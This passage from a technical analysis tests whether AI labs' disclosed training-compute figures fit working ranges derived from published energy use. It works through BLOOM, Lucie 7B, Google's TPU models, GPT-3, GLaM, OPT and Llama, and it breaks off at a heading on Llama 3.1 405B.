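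With the measured share, BLOOM's position is between 32% and 45%. These limits are approximate because processors and fans also work harder during training, and because Luccioni and colleagues obtained the 200 kW from separate experiments, not a log of the whole run. Still, they suggest that the usual shortcut understates the chips' share, and therefore the ceiling, by a quarter or more.

### Why some papers give 81 tonnes and others 50.5

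Le Scao and colleagues put BLOOM's training emissions at about 81 tonnes, and Luccioni and colleagues put them at 50.5. The two papers appeared within weeks of each other and share an author, and the first refers readers to the second for details. Both give 11 tonnes for manufacturing and 25 tonnes for the electricity used in training. The whole difference is in idle consumption, which Le Scao and colleagues put at 45 tonnes and Luccioni and colleagues at 14.6.

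The smaller figure is easier to believe. At the 57 grams of CO2 per kWh that both papers use for the French grid, 45 tonnes would take about 790,000 kWh, or an average of 280 kW over the run. That is more than the 200 kW the entire system drew while training. Luccioni and colleagues' preprint of November 2022 already had 50.5 tonnes, so the 81 tonnes isn't an older total that they later corrected. Neither paper explains where the 45 tonnes came from.

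Emissions are a poor basis for estimating a run's energy. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which fills in missing details for many models, estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM instead of 25 and attributes the gap to assuming a different location and electricity mix. Converting 220 tonnes back at 57 grams per kWh gives 3.9 million kWh, nine times BLOOM's rated energy. The value used for the French grid also varies. The assessment of Lucie 7B uses 21.7 grams per kWh for 2024, which would turn BLOOM's 433,196 kWh into 9 tonnes.

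### Lucie 7B's energy per GPU-hour

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) starts from electricity readings that Jean Zay's operator took on the H100 partition during the last 273 days of 2025, scaled to a full year. The partition's computing and storage used 8,512 MWh. Cooling and power conditioning used another 1,787 MWh, which makes the PUE 1.21.

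Over the year, users took up about 11.39 million GPU-hours on the partition's 1,456 chips. Dividing 8,512 MWh by those hours gives 0.75 kWh per GPU-hour before cooling. An H100 alone would use 0.70 kWh in an hour at its rated 700 W. Because the 0.75 kWh also covers processors, memory, storage and the time when chips had no job, the H100s must have averaged well under their rated power.

Training Lucie 7B took 574,564 of these GPU-hours and covered about 2.3 trillion tokens. The chips' share of server energy, 55%, comes from the ratings of NVIDIA's DGX H100.

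| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server energy | 574,564 × 0.747 kWh | 429,000 kWh |
| Chip energy | 429,000 kWh × 0.55 | 236,000 kWh |
| Ceiling | 236,000 × 5.1 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| Working range | 20% to 60% of the ceiling | 2.4 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Count from the model | 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2.3 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^22 FLOPs |
| Position | 9.7 × 10^22 ÷ 1.2 × 10^24 | 8% |

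Lucie's ceiling is almost the same as BLOOM's, but BLOOM's run performed four times as many FLOPs.

The chips' 55% share of server energy is uncertain. It could be lower, because Jean Zay's H100 servers have two processors for every four GPUs, while the DGX has two for every eight. It could also be higher, because liquid cooling replaces much of the work of fans, and BLOOM's measurements gave a higher share than NVIDIA's ratings suggest. If all the server energy had reached the chips, the ceiling would be 2.2 × 10^24 and Lucie's position 4.4%. GPU-hours alone give a utilisation of 4.7%. Depending on the figure used, Lucie's count would have to be 2.5 to 4.5 times higher to reach the bottom of the range.

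Jean Zay also publishes an "energy reuse effectiveness" of 0.93 for its H100 partition. This figure subtracts the waste heat that the site pipes into a district heating network. Someone estimating the servers' energy from the site's total electricity would overstate it by 30% if they used 0.93 in place of the PUE.

### Why is Lucie's position so low?

The chips may have processed more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Léobet and colleagues give that number as the size of the training corpus after multiple passes, when describing tokenisation (splitting text into tokens). According to the model card from OpenLLM-France, the developers upsampled some of the data, meaning that they repeated parts of it to balance the mixture. If the corpus figure doesn't fully include these repeats, the true count is higher. But even doubling the count would leave Lucie outside the range, because it would need 5.7 trillion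 tokens to reach 20% of the ceiling in the table and 9.7 trillion to reach 20% utilisation of its GPU-hours.

The GPU-hours might also include work other than the final run. At 20% utilisation, 9.7 × 10^22 FLOPs takes about 136,000 GPU-hours, so three quarters of the reported total would have to have gone to other work. Léobet and colleagues say their figure covers the documented training campaign, and that they did not separately account for earlier failed runs and experiments. They think this makes their footprint estimate too low, which suggests that the total leaves out most of those hours. The model card's figure, about 550,000 GPU-hours on 512 H100s, is only 4% lower.

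Time spent waiting for the machine doesn't seem to be the explanation either. On 512 chips, 574,564 GPU-hours is 47 days of continuous running, and the campaign lasted about three months, so the total appears to cover only the time when jobs held the chips. It could still include crashed jobs or stretches of training that the team had to repeat.

That leaves low throughput, which I expect is most of the explanation if the published totals are roughly right. Lucie's H100s averaged 47 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic each, less than half the rate of BLOOM's older A100s. According to *luciole ablation 1B en1.0*, a model card for a later 1-billion-parameter experiment on Jean Zay, training on 100 billion tokens took about 555 GPU-hours on 64 H100s. That works out to about 30% utilisation, which is ordinary. This is weak evidence about Lucie, because a small model on 64 chips is easier to run efficiently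 than a larger one on 512. But it does rule out a problem with the partition that limits every job to 5%.

Léobet and colleagues don't report the training speed or break down the GPU-hours by job, so their assessment doesn't settle the question. They ask other developers to publish logs for individual runs, and a log of tokens per second for Lucie would be enough to distinguish slow training from lost or repeated work.

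A regulator with only the electricity and the GPU-hours would have inferred at least 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs for Lucie, about 2.5 times the count from its published size and data. The regulator might have suspected that the developer had hidden a run or understated the model. But the same energy figure is enough to show that Lucie is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Lucie's highest ceiling, 2.2 × 10^24, is less than a quarter of the threshold, and BLOOM's is about an eighth.

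## Do Google's models and GPT-3 fall inside their ranges?

Google's language models fall inside their working ranges. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, falls at or just below the bottom of its range. Google's energy data are better than BLOOM's or Lucie's because its engineers measured how much power the machines drew. For most of these models, though, Google calculated both the FLOP and energy totals from the same count of chip-days, so an error in that count would not show up in the comparison. Only GLaM, a model from 2021, has FLOP and energy figures from separate records.

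Most of the data comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a paper meant to correct outside estimates of AI's emissions. It gives the inputs for GPT-3 and four Google models: T5, a general-purpose text model; Meena, a chatbot; GShard, a translation model; and Switch Transformer, a very large experimental model. Google trained its four models on TPU v3 chips in 2019 and 2020.

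| Model | Chips | Days | System power per chip (W) | Achieved TFLOP/s per chip | Total FLOPs | PUE | Energy (MWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 512 TPU v3 | 20 | 310 | 45.6 | 4.05 × 10^22 | 1.12 | 85.7 |
| Meena | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 289 | 42.3 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 1.09 | 232 |
| GShard | 1,024 TPU v3 | 3.1 | 288 | 48.0 | 1.33 × 10^22 | 1.09 | 24.1 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,024 TPU v3 | 27 | 245 | 34.4 | 8.22 × 10^22 | 1.10 | 179 |
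| GPT-3 | 10,000 V100 | 14.8 | 330 | 24.6 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1.10 | 1,287 |

The energy column is chips × hours × system power × PUE. For T5 that gives 85.3 MWh, which matches the published 85.7 MWh apart from rounding.

### System power and chip power

System power is the whole server's power draw divided by its number of accelerators. Patterson and colleagues count the chip, its memory, the network interface, the fans and the host (the ordinary processor that feeds data to the accelerators).

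The recipe uses the accelerators' share of this. *TPU v4* gives an average of 220 W for a TPU v3 chip and its memory, and the four Google models averaged 283 W of system power, so the accelerators' share is about 78%. This is approximate because Google measured the 220 W on a mix of production applications and the 283 W on these four models.

For T5, the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
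| --- | --- | --- |
| Server energy | 85,700 kWh ÷ 1.12 | 76,500 kWh |
| Chip energy | 76,500 kWh × 220 ÷ 283 | 59,500 kWh |
| Ceiling | 59,500 × 2.0 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Working range | 20% to 60% of the ceiling | 2.4 × 10^22 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOPs |
| Position | 4.05 × 10^22 ÷ 1.2 × 10^23 | 34% |

The other three give similar results.

| Model | Ceiling (FLOPs) | Working range (FLOPs) | Disclosed FLOPs | Position |
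| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meena | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 to 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 34% |
| GShard | 3.5 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^21 to 2.1 × 10^22 | 1.33 × 10^22 | 38% |
| Switch Transformer | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.1 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 | 8.22 × 10^22 | 32% |

All four models fall well inside their ranges, but that result depends on how an outsider estimates chip power from system power. Someone without Google's chip measurements might use a ratio from another company's servers. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) multiplies chip power by 2.03 to cover the rest of the system, based on NVIDIA's DGX H100. At that ratio, chips draw 49% of system power.

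| Assumption | T5 | Meena | GShard | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All server energy reaches the chips | 26% | 26% | 30% | 25% |
| Chips get 78%, from Google's measurements | 34% | 34% | 38% | 32% |
| Chips get 49%, from NVIDIA's server ratings | 53% | 53% | 61% | 51% |
| Chips get 78%, but efficiency uses the 450 W rating | 69% | 69% | 79% | 66% |

The last row follows the recipe most literally by using TPU v3's 450 W rating, and all four honest disclosures would fail for being too high. According to Patterson and colleagues, the rating is so far from the actual draw because TPU v2 and v3 can't raise their clock speed to use up spare power. NVIDIA's GPUs can, so they tend to run near their rating. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that TPUs draw 43% of their rated power on average during training and GPUs 75%. An outsider would therefore need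 to know which chipmaker's rating to trust before the test could work.

### How steady was the energy per FLOP?

Dividing each model's speed by its system power gives its FLOPs per joule of server energy. T5 and Meena both got 0.15 TFLOP per joule, GShard 0.17 and Switch Transformer 0.14. The highest figure is only 19% above the lowest, although the highest chip utilisation (39%, for GShard) was 40% above the lowest (28%, for Switch Transformer). Switch Transformer's chips did the fewest operations per second and also drew the least power, a pattern that should make metered energy more informative about compute than GPU-hours.

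The evidence for this pattern is four runs by one company on one kind of chip. If the pattern held generally, a regulator could estimate a TPU v3 run's FLOPs from its server energy to within about 10%, but a later Google dialogue model, LaMDA, doesn't fit. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that the model ran on 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 57.7 days at 56.5% utilisation, for a total of 3.55 × 10^23 FLOPs. The model's published energy is 451 MWh. At 0.15 TFLOP per joule, that energy corresponds to 2.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is too low by a factor of 1.6.

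LaMDA's position is 55%, inside the range but near the top. Google's researchers estimated the run's energy using the 289 W from Meena instead of measuring it, and Meena's chips did about 40% less arithmetic per second than LaMDA's. LaMDA's chips probably drew more power, which would make the true energy higher and the true position lower.

*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that energy per FLOP stays constant. It argues that FLOPs are a poor guide to energy use because fetching data from main memory takes far more energy than arithmetic. It puts one memory access at 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and one 16-bit FLOP at 0.21, a ratio of about 6,000. It also cites an automated design search that found models that ran faster despite using 2.4 times as many FLOPs.

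At 0.21 picojoules each, T5's operations would account for only about 10 W of its 310 W of system power. Older chips need more energy per operation, so the true figure for TPU v3 is higher, but the arithmetic still takes a small part of the total. An energy-based estimate therefore works only if the energy used for everything else, mainly moving data, stays roughly in proportion to the arithmetic. It seems to have done so for these four models.

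Energy use is not proportional to FLOPs when a site mixes different kinds of work. Google measured its machine-learning energy use over one week in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and each time it was 10% to 15% of the company's total. The same work accounted for 70% to 80% of the company's FLOPs. Machine learning therefore performed at least 13 times as many FLOPs per joule as everything else, so a whole data centre's energy use would be a poor guide to its FLOPs without a breakdown of the jobs.

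### What Google's totals can and cannot test

A profiling tool gave Google the FLOPs per second that each chip performed. Patterson and colleagues then calculated the totals:

FLOPs = achieved speed × chips × time

Energy = system power × chips × time × PUE

Dividing one total by the other cancels out the number of chips and the training time. If Google had recorded 10 days for T5 when the run really took 20, both totals would be half their true values and T5's position in the range would still be 34%. The test checks whether the speed and power Google measured have a plausible ratio for the hardware, which they do, but it doesn't check how large the run was.

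Checking the size would require a count from the model, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Patterson and colleagues don't list the token counts. Dividing their FLOP totals by 6N gives about 0.6 trillion tokens for T5, 7 trillion for Meena and 9 trillion for Switch Transformer (using its active parameters), while GLaM's whole dataset held 1.6 trillion. Meena and Switch Transformer may have gone over their data many times. The profiler may also have counted arithmetic that the formula leaves out, such as recomputation, in which case Google's totals are not quite the quantity that regulators ask for.

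### GPT-3's energy figure comes from its FLOP count

Patterson and colleagues work at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, and they had no logs from GPT-3's training. They pieced its energy together from four facts:

- OpenAI had published the total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs.
- OpenAI told them that a V100 ran GPT-3 at 24.6 TFLOP/s and 330 W.
- OpenAI also gave them the data centre's PUE, 1.10.
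- An NVIDIA press release suggested that OpenAI had used 10,000 chips.

The training time follows from these:

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 × 10^12) = 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days

Multiplying the training time by 10,000 chips, 330 W and the PUE gives 1,287 MWh. Patterson and colleagues point out that the number of chips doesn't affect the result, because fewer chips would have taken longer.

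So the energy is back-calculated, and it can't test the FLOP count. If the full 330 W went to the chips, GPT-3's position is

(24.6 ÷ 125) × (300 ÷ 330) = 18%

For GPT-3's 1,287 MWh, the working range would be 3.5 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOPs. GPT-3's FLOP count is about 10% below the bottom of that range, so a regulator applying the recipe mechanically would flag a disclosure that nobody has reason to doubt.

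GPT-3 falls short mainly because its V100s ran at only 19.7% of their peak rate. Patterson and colleagues don't explain the low rate, but memory may be part of the reason, since their 2022 paper notes that chipmakers find it easier to add arithmetic speed than memory bandwidth. On paper, a V100 offers 1.5 times as many FLOPs per joule as a TPU v3 at its 450 W rating. In these measurements, the TPU v3 delivered twice as many FLOPs per joule as the V100, so ranking the two chips from their data sheets alone would have put them in the wrong order.

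The rest of the shortfall depends on what the 330 W covers. Patterson and colleagues list it as system power, but if each V100 drew its rated 300 W, only 30 W per chip would be left for the host, fans and network. That seems too little, so the chips probably drew less. At 75% of rated power, which *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gives as typical for GPUs, each chip would have drawn 225 W and GPT-3's position would be 26%, inside the range. Any draw below about 295 W would also put it in the range.

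GPT-3's size and training data give better support for OpenAI's count. The model has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that comes to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs, almost exactly the published total.

The 1,287 MWh estimate for GPT-3 has since become a standard comparison. Google's GLaM and LaMDA papers both compare their models with it, and the 405 "V100 years" in the 2022 paper is the same calculation in other units. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, estimates GPT-3's emissions at around 400 tonnes of CO2. At the same carbon intensity, that corresponds to about 930 MWh, more than a quarter lower. Neither estimate comes from metered energy use.

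Google has also estimated emissions from FLOPs without first estimating energy. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* multiplies GPT-3's FLOPs by the emissions per FLOP of a newer chip, TPU v5p, to get about 83 million grams, or 83 metric tons, of CO2. The paper mistakenly prints this as 83 million metric tons.

### GLaM, where the two figures are independent

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google language model with 1.2 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 96.6 billion. Google trained it on 280 billion tokens, using 1,024 TPU v4 chips for 574 hours. The chips averaged 326 W of system power each and the PUE was 1.11, so the run used 213 MWh.

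They publish no FLOP total for training, but the formula gives one:

C ≈ 6 × 96.6 × 10^9 × 280 × 10^9 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs

This FLOP count is calculated only from the model's size and its training data, and the energy only from the chips, the time and the power, so neither depends on the other.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server energy | 213,000 kWh ÷ 1.11 | 192,000 kWh |
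| Chip energy | 192,000 kWh × 170 ÷ 326 | 100,000 kWh |
| Ceiling | 100,000 × 5.8 × 10^18 | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Working range | 20% to 60% of the ceiling | 1.2 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Position | 1.6 × 10^23 ÷ 5.8 × 10^23 | 28% |

GLaM falls inside its working range, which corresponds to 200 billion to 600 billion training tokens. The test would have detected an error if Google had reported half the true number of tokens, but not if it had reported double.

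The chips' share of server energy matters even more here than for TPU v3. It is 52% for TPU v4 (170 W of 326 W), compared with 78% for TPU v3, probably partly because each host serves four v4 chips but eight v3 chips, so each v4 chip accounts for twice as large a share of its host's power. If the outsider had assumed that all the server energy reached the chips, GLaM's position would have been 15%, a failure. If they had assumed TPU v3's share, it would have been 19%, just outside the range.

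Du and colleagues also give 456 MWh for the complete training on 600 billion tokens. The position is again 28%, but this isn't a second test, because the 456 MWh is the 213 MWh scaled up by the number of tokens. Mistakenly pairing 456 MWh with 280 billion tokens would give 13%.

The complete GLaM run used slightly more FLOPs than GPT-3 (3.5 × 10^23 against 3.14 × 10^23) but consumed about a third of the energy. Someone who knew the two energy figures but not the chips would have guessed that GPT-3 was a much larger computation.

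### Mixture-of-experts models

GLaM, GShard and Switch Transformer are mixture-of-experts models. In GLaM, every other layer contains 64 alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small gating network picks two of them to process each token, so the other 62 do no arithmetic for that token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% |
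| GShard | about 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |

A FLOP count that used total parameters would be too high by a factor of 12 for GLaM, 400 for GShard and 1,000 for Switch Transformer. Comparing the counts with the energy figures would reveal the error, because GLaM's count would be 2.0 × 10^24, about 3.5 times its ceiling, and the other two would be more than 100 times theirs.

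Smaller disagreements about the number of active parameters would barely change GLaM's position in its range. Du and colleagues also state that GLaM needs 180 billion FLOPs per token to make a prediction. At two FLOPs per parameter, that implies 90 billion active parameters, which lowers GLaM's position from 28% to 26%.

The mixture-of-experts design doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on utilisation. GShard had the highest of the four TPU v3 models and Switch Transformer the lowest. GLaM's 28% is low for its chip, since *TPU v4* reports that a large language model averaged about 60% of peak. But Patterson and colleagues' measurements of two small translation models on the same chip work out at 27% and 34%.

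Errors this large do happen. In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts estimated the emissions of a Google project that had searched automatically for better model designs. They assumed that Google had tested each candidate at full size, but it had used a much smaller version of the task, so their estimate of the computation was 18.7 times too high. Google later put the search at 2.91 × 10^21 FLOPs and 7.5 MWh on TPU v2 chips. Even if all that energy had reached the chips, their 280 W rating implies a ceiling of 4 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the mistaken estimate was about 13 times higher than was possible. The energy figure would have revealed the error, but Google hadn't published one at the time.

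### PaLM, and how old these chips are

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google presented in 2022, is the largest of these runs. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), whose researchers used the same data centre as PaLM, reports that PaLM ran on 6,144 TPU v4 chips for 1,200 hours and on 3,072 for another 336 hours, a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. *Astronomia ex machina* gives PaLM's system power as 378.5 W per chip, so the run used about 3,200 MWh before cooling.

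If the chips drew 170 W of that, the ceiling is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOPs and the working range is 1.7 × 10^24 to 5.0 × 10^24. Neither source gives PaLM's FLOP total, so we can't check whether it falls inside the range. By the simple formula, it would if Google trained PaLM on between 0.5 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

System power per TPU v4 chip varies between Google's papers, from 326 W for GLaM to 343 W in *Primer* (2021), a study of more efficient model designs, and 378.5 W for PaLM. Assuming the chip itself draws 170 W in each case, its share of system power falls from 52% to 45%. If the chips drew more than that in the PaLM run, the compute ceiling estimated from its energy would be higher.

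All of this hardware is several generations old. Google dates TPU v3 to 2018 and TPU v4 to 2021, and the V100 came out in 2017. Ironwood, Google's 2025 chip, peaks at 2,307 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly 19 times TPU v3's peak. Its rated efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic is about 16 times TPU v3's. Applying TPU v3's efficiency to an Ironwood run would give a compute ceiling far below the true one, so an ordinary run would appear impossible.

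The positions may not carry over to newer chips either. Google reports electricity emissions, before credit for clean energy purchases, of 793 grams of CO2 per 10^18 useful FLOPs for TPU v4 and 195 grams for Ironwood. If both figures assume the same grid, Ironwood gets about four times as many useful FLOPs per joule as TPU v4. Its rated efficiency, counted in 8-bit arithmetic, is six times as high, so the same kind of run would have a position about a third lower on Ironwood, and GLaM's 28% would become 19%.

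## Do Meta's OPT and Llama models fall inside their ranges?

Most of these models fall inside their ranges. LLaMA-65B has a position of 48%, Llama 2 70B is at 43%, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest run tested here, is at about 36%. OPT-175B is at 35% if its energy figure covers only productive training time, and at about 20% if it covers the full two months of the run. Llama 3.1 8B falls below its range, at 14%.

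All of these energy figures are calculated from rated power rather than metered. For OPT, LLaMA-65B and Llama 3.1 405B, the GPU-hours also seem to be derived from the training speed, or have to be estimated from it. Where these three models fall relative to their ranges therefore mostly reflects the utilisation that Meta measured, and is weak evidence that the FLOP counts are right.

### How Meta calculates energy

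Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced Meta's first Llama models, use this formula:

Wh = GPU-hours × GPU power consumption × PUE

*LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models* sets GPU power at 400 W, the A100's rating, and PUE at 1.1. LLaMA-65B took 1,022,362 GPU-hours, which gives 409 MWh of chip energy and a published total of 449 MWh. Both constants cancel when that energy is converted back to compute, so the test compares GPU-hours with FLOPs.

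The formula omits the energy used by server parts other than the chips. An outsider who treated the 449 MWh as a site's meter reading would assign only half of the server energy to the chips, which would put LLaMA-65B's position at about 95%.

Meta used the same method for Llama 2. The FLOP counts below come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, and the ceilings are GPU-hours × peak rate.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | GPU-hours (A100) | Chip energy (MWh) | FLOPs | Ceiling (FLOPs) | Position |
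| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.0 | 82,432 | 33 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 9.3 × 10^22 | 43% |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.0 | 135,168 | 54 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 51% |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.4 | 530,432 | 212 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 46% |
| LLaMA-65B | 1.4 | 1,022,362 | 409 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 | 184,320 | 74 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.0 | 368,640 | 147 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 38% |
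| Llama 2 34B | 2.0 | 1,038,336 | 363 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 1,720,320 | 688 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 43% |

All eight models fall well within their working ranges. The range is 2.3 × 10^23 to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOPs for LLaMA-65B and 3.9 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs for Llama 2 70B.

LLaMA-65B's result is less impressive than it looks. Touvron and colleagues say their code processed around 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 GPUs, so 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 21 days. To one decimal place, that is 20.8 days, and 2,048 GPUs running for 20.8 days comes to 1,022,362 GPU-hours, the published figure. Meta therefore seems to have calculated the GPU-hours from the speed and the number of tokens. If so, the published figure excludes any time lost to failures, and the 48% is the utilisation at 380 tokens per second.

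I can't rule out something similar for Llama 2, whose GPU-hours are suspiciously round. The 13B model's figure is exactly twice the 7B model's, and the 70B model's equals exactly 35 days on 2,048 GPUs.

### Cooling and power caps in the Llama 2 figures

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Llama 2* that a GPU's power use varies with its utilisation, and that their estimate leaves out networking, the rest of the servers and cooling. But their emissions figures do seem to include cooling. For the 70B model, 1,720,320 hours × 400 W × a PUE of 1.1 × 0.385 kg of CO2 per kWh gives 291.42 tonnes, which matches the published figure. The PUE and carbon intensity are the values from the LLaMA paper. Anyone who converted the emissions back into energy would get 757 MWh, and would overstate the chip energy by 10% unless they divided by the PUE.

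Meta also trained Llama 2 on two clusters, one that limited each A100 to 400 W and one that limited it to 350 W. Meta reasonably used the 350 W limit to calculate the 34B model's energy, 363 MWh. A tester who converts that figure to FLOPs with the standard A100 efficiency, which assumes 400 W, gets a position of 40% instead of 35%.

### Why OPT has two energy figures

OPT-175B is a language model that Meta released in 2022 and built to match GPT-3's size and performance. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they trained it on 992 A100s. Le Scao and colleagues put its training energy at 324 MWh when comparing it with BLOOM, and Touvron and colleagues put it at 356 MWh when they applied the LLaMA formula to older models.

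The two figures differ only by the PUE. Touvron and colleagues assumed that training took 34 days, citing OPT's public logs. On 992 GPUs, that is 809,472 GPU-hours, which comes to 324 MWh at 400 W and 356 MWh after multiplying by 1.1. (The same formula raises BLOOM's energy from 433 MWh to about 475 MWh.)

### OPT's three FLOP counts

OPT's FLOP count is harder to establish than its energy use. The training corpus held about 180 billion tokens, but the team planned the learning-rate schedule over 300 billion, the number GPT-3 trained on. Training on 180 billion tokens would take 1.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, and training on 300 billion would take 3.15 × 10^23. The larger token count is more likely, and would mean that the model saw much of its data more than once.

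Meta's own total is higher still, at 4.30 × 10^23 FLOPs, according to *OPT 175B*, a page about the run on Glenn Lockwood's website that cites Meta's final project update. Recomputation would explain most of the difference, since 300 billion tokens at 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6 would take 4.2 × 10^23. The Commission lets providers exclude recomputation, so 3.15 × 10^23 is probably the better count to test.

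Zhang and colleagues report speeds of up to 147 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 47% of the A100's peak. Dividing each FLOP count by the combined speed of 992 GPUs gives the time that the run would have needed without interruptions:

| FLOP count | Basis | Uninterrupted time at 147 TFLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 × 10^23 | 180 billion tokens | 15 days |
| 3.15 × 10^23 | 300 billion tokens | 25 days |
| 4.30 × 10^23 | Meta's total | 34 days |

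The last row matches the 34 days behind both energy figures. So the 34 days is probably how long the run would have taken if nothing had gone wrong, rather than how long it took. In that case, OPT's energy was calculated from its FLOP count, and testing the 4.30 × 10^23 against that energy gives 47%, which is just 147 TFLOP/s divided by 312.

### What restarts do to the test

OPT's training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 calendar days. Susan Zhang, the paper's lead author, gives 56 days of training. Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook of the run, so OPT is an unusually good case for studying how lost work affects an energy-based estimate.

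Running 992 GPUs for 56 days takes 1.33 million GPU-hours and 533 MWh at the chips' rated power. Running them for 63 days takes 1.5 million GPU-hours and 600 MWh. Each FLOP count then has three possible positions.

| FLOP count | 34 days | 56 days | 63 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 × 10^23 | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| 3.15 × 10^23 | 35% | 21% | 19% |
| 4.30 × 10^23 | 47% | 29% | 26% |

Using the most likely count, OPT falls just inside its range if the run took 56 days and just outside it if the run took 63. A regulator with complete cluster records would have been more suspicious of OPT than one with only the published energy figure.

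Estimates of the lost time differ because they start from different FLOP counts. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) compares an ideal 25 days with an actual 57 and attributes the difference, 56% of the actual time, to failures. Lockwood starts from 4.30 × 10^23 FLOPs and estimates that the job was running 52% to 59% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues describe two main problems, one of which was hardware failure. It led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, engineers paused training, ran diagnostic tests, removed the faulty machines and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically.

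The other cause was that the model's error sometimes began to grow instead of shrink. When that happened, the engineers lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, and restarted from an earlier copy. They also tried a simpler method of updating the parameters, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

These two kinds of loss would affect metered energy differently. Chips waiting for engineers to find a broken machine do no useful arithmetic and draw less power. Chips running steps that the team later discards draw full power and perform real FLOPs, but the official count leaves those FLOPs out. GPU-hours include both losses in full, so rated energy overstates the energy used during the pauses.

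Energy measured for the whole project would also include experiments. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the final run emitted 75 tonnes of CO2, and that the total is about twice that with downtime, comparison models and ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta's announcement of the model, says that research and development can sometimes take ten times as many resources as the final training run.

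LLaMA is a milder example. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing all the LLaMA models took 2,048 GPUs for about five months and used 2,638 MWh, of which the four published runs account for 777 MWh. The four models' combined FLOPs have a position of about 14% when compared with the whole project's energy, although each model on its own is above 40%.

### How much time do other runs lose?

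The share of a run's time that ends up in the finished model now has a name, goodput. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines it as the time spent on training steps that the developer kept, divided by the run's total duration. With rated energy, the position is then

Position = utilisation while training × goodput

For OPT, 47% × (25 ÷ 56) is 21%, as in the table above.

Beam's pretraining run lasted 21.9 days and had a goodput of 77%. Goodput rose to 92% in the last fifth of the steps, after the team had fixed various problems. The 21.9 days include 1.7 days when the cluster was busy with something else. Without those days, goodput would be about 83%.

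Lost work can also show up as extra energy use. *LLM360 K2* (2025) uses the LLaMA formula for K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model, and gets 430.8 MWh for pretraining. Its developers then spent another 30 days dealing with sudden jumps in the model's error, using a further 129.3 MWh. Including that energy would cut K2's position by almost a quarter, so the result depends noticeably on whether a developer counts it.

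Large clusters don't necessarily lose more training time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training, despite 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day.

The working range doesn't account for any of this. A run with 95% goodput needs 21% utilisation while training to reach the bottom of the range. The required utilisation rises to 26% at Beam's goodput of 77%, and to 45% at OPT's goodput of 45%. A run with good chips and fast code could therefore fall below the range if bad luck lowered its goodput enough.

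### Llama 3.1 405B

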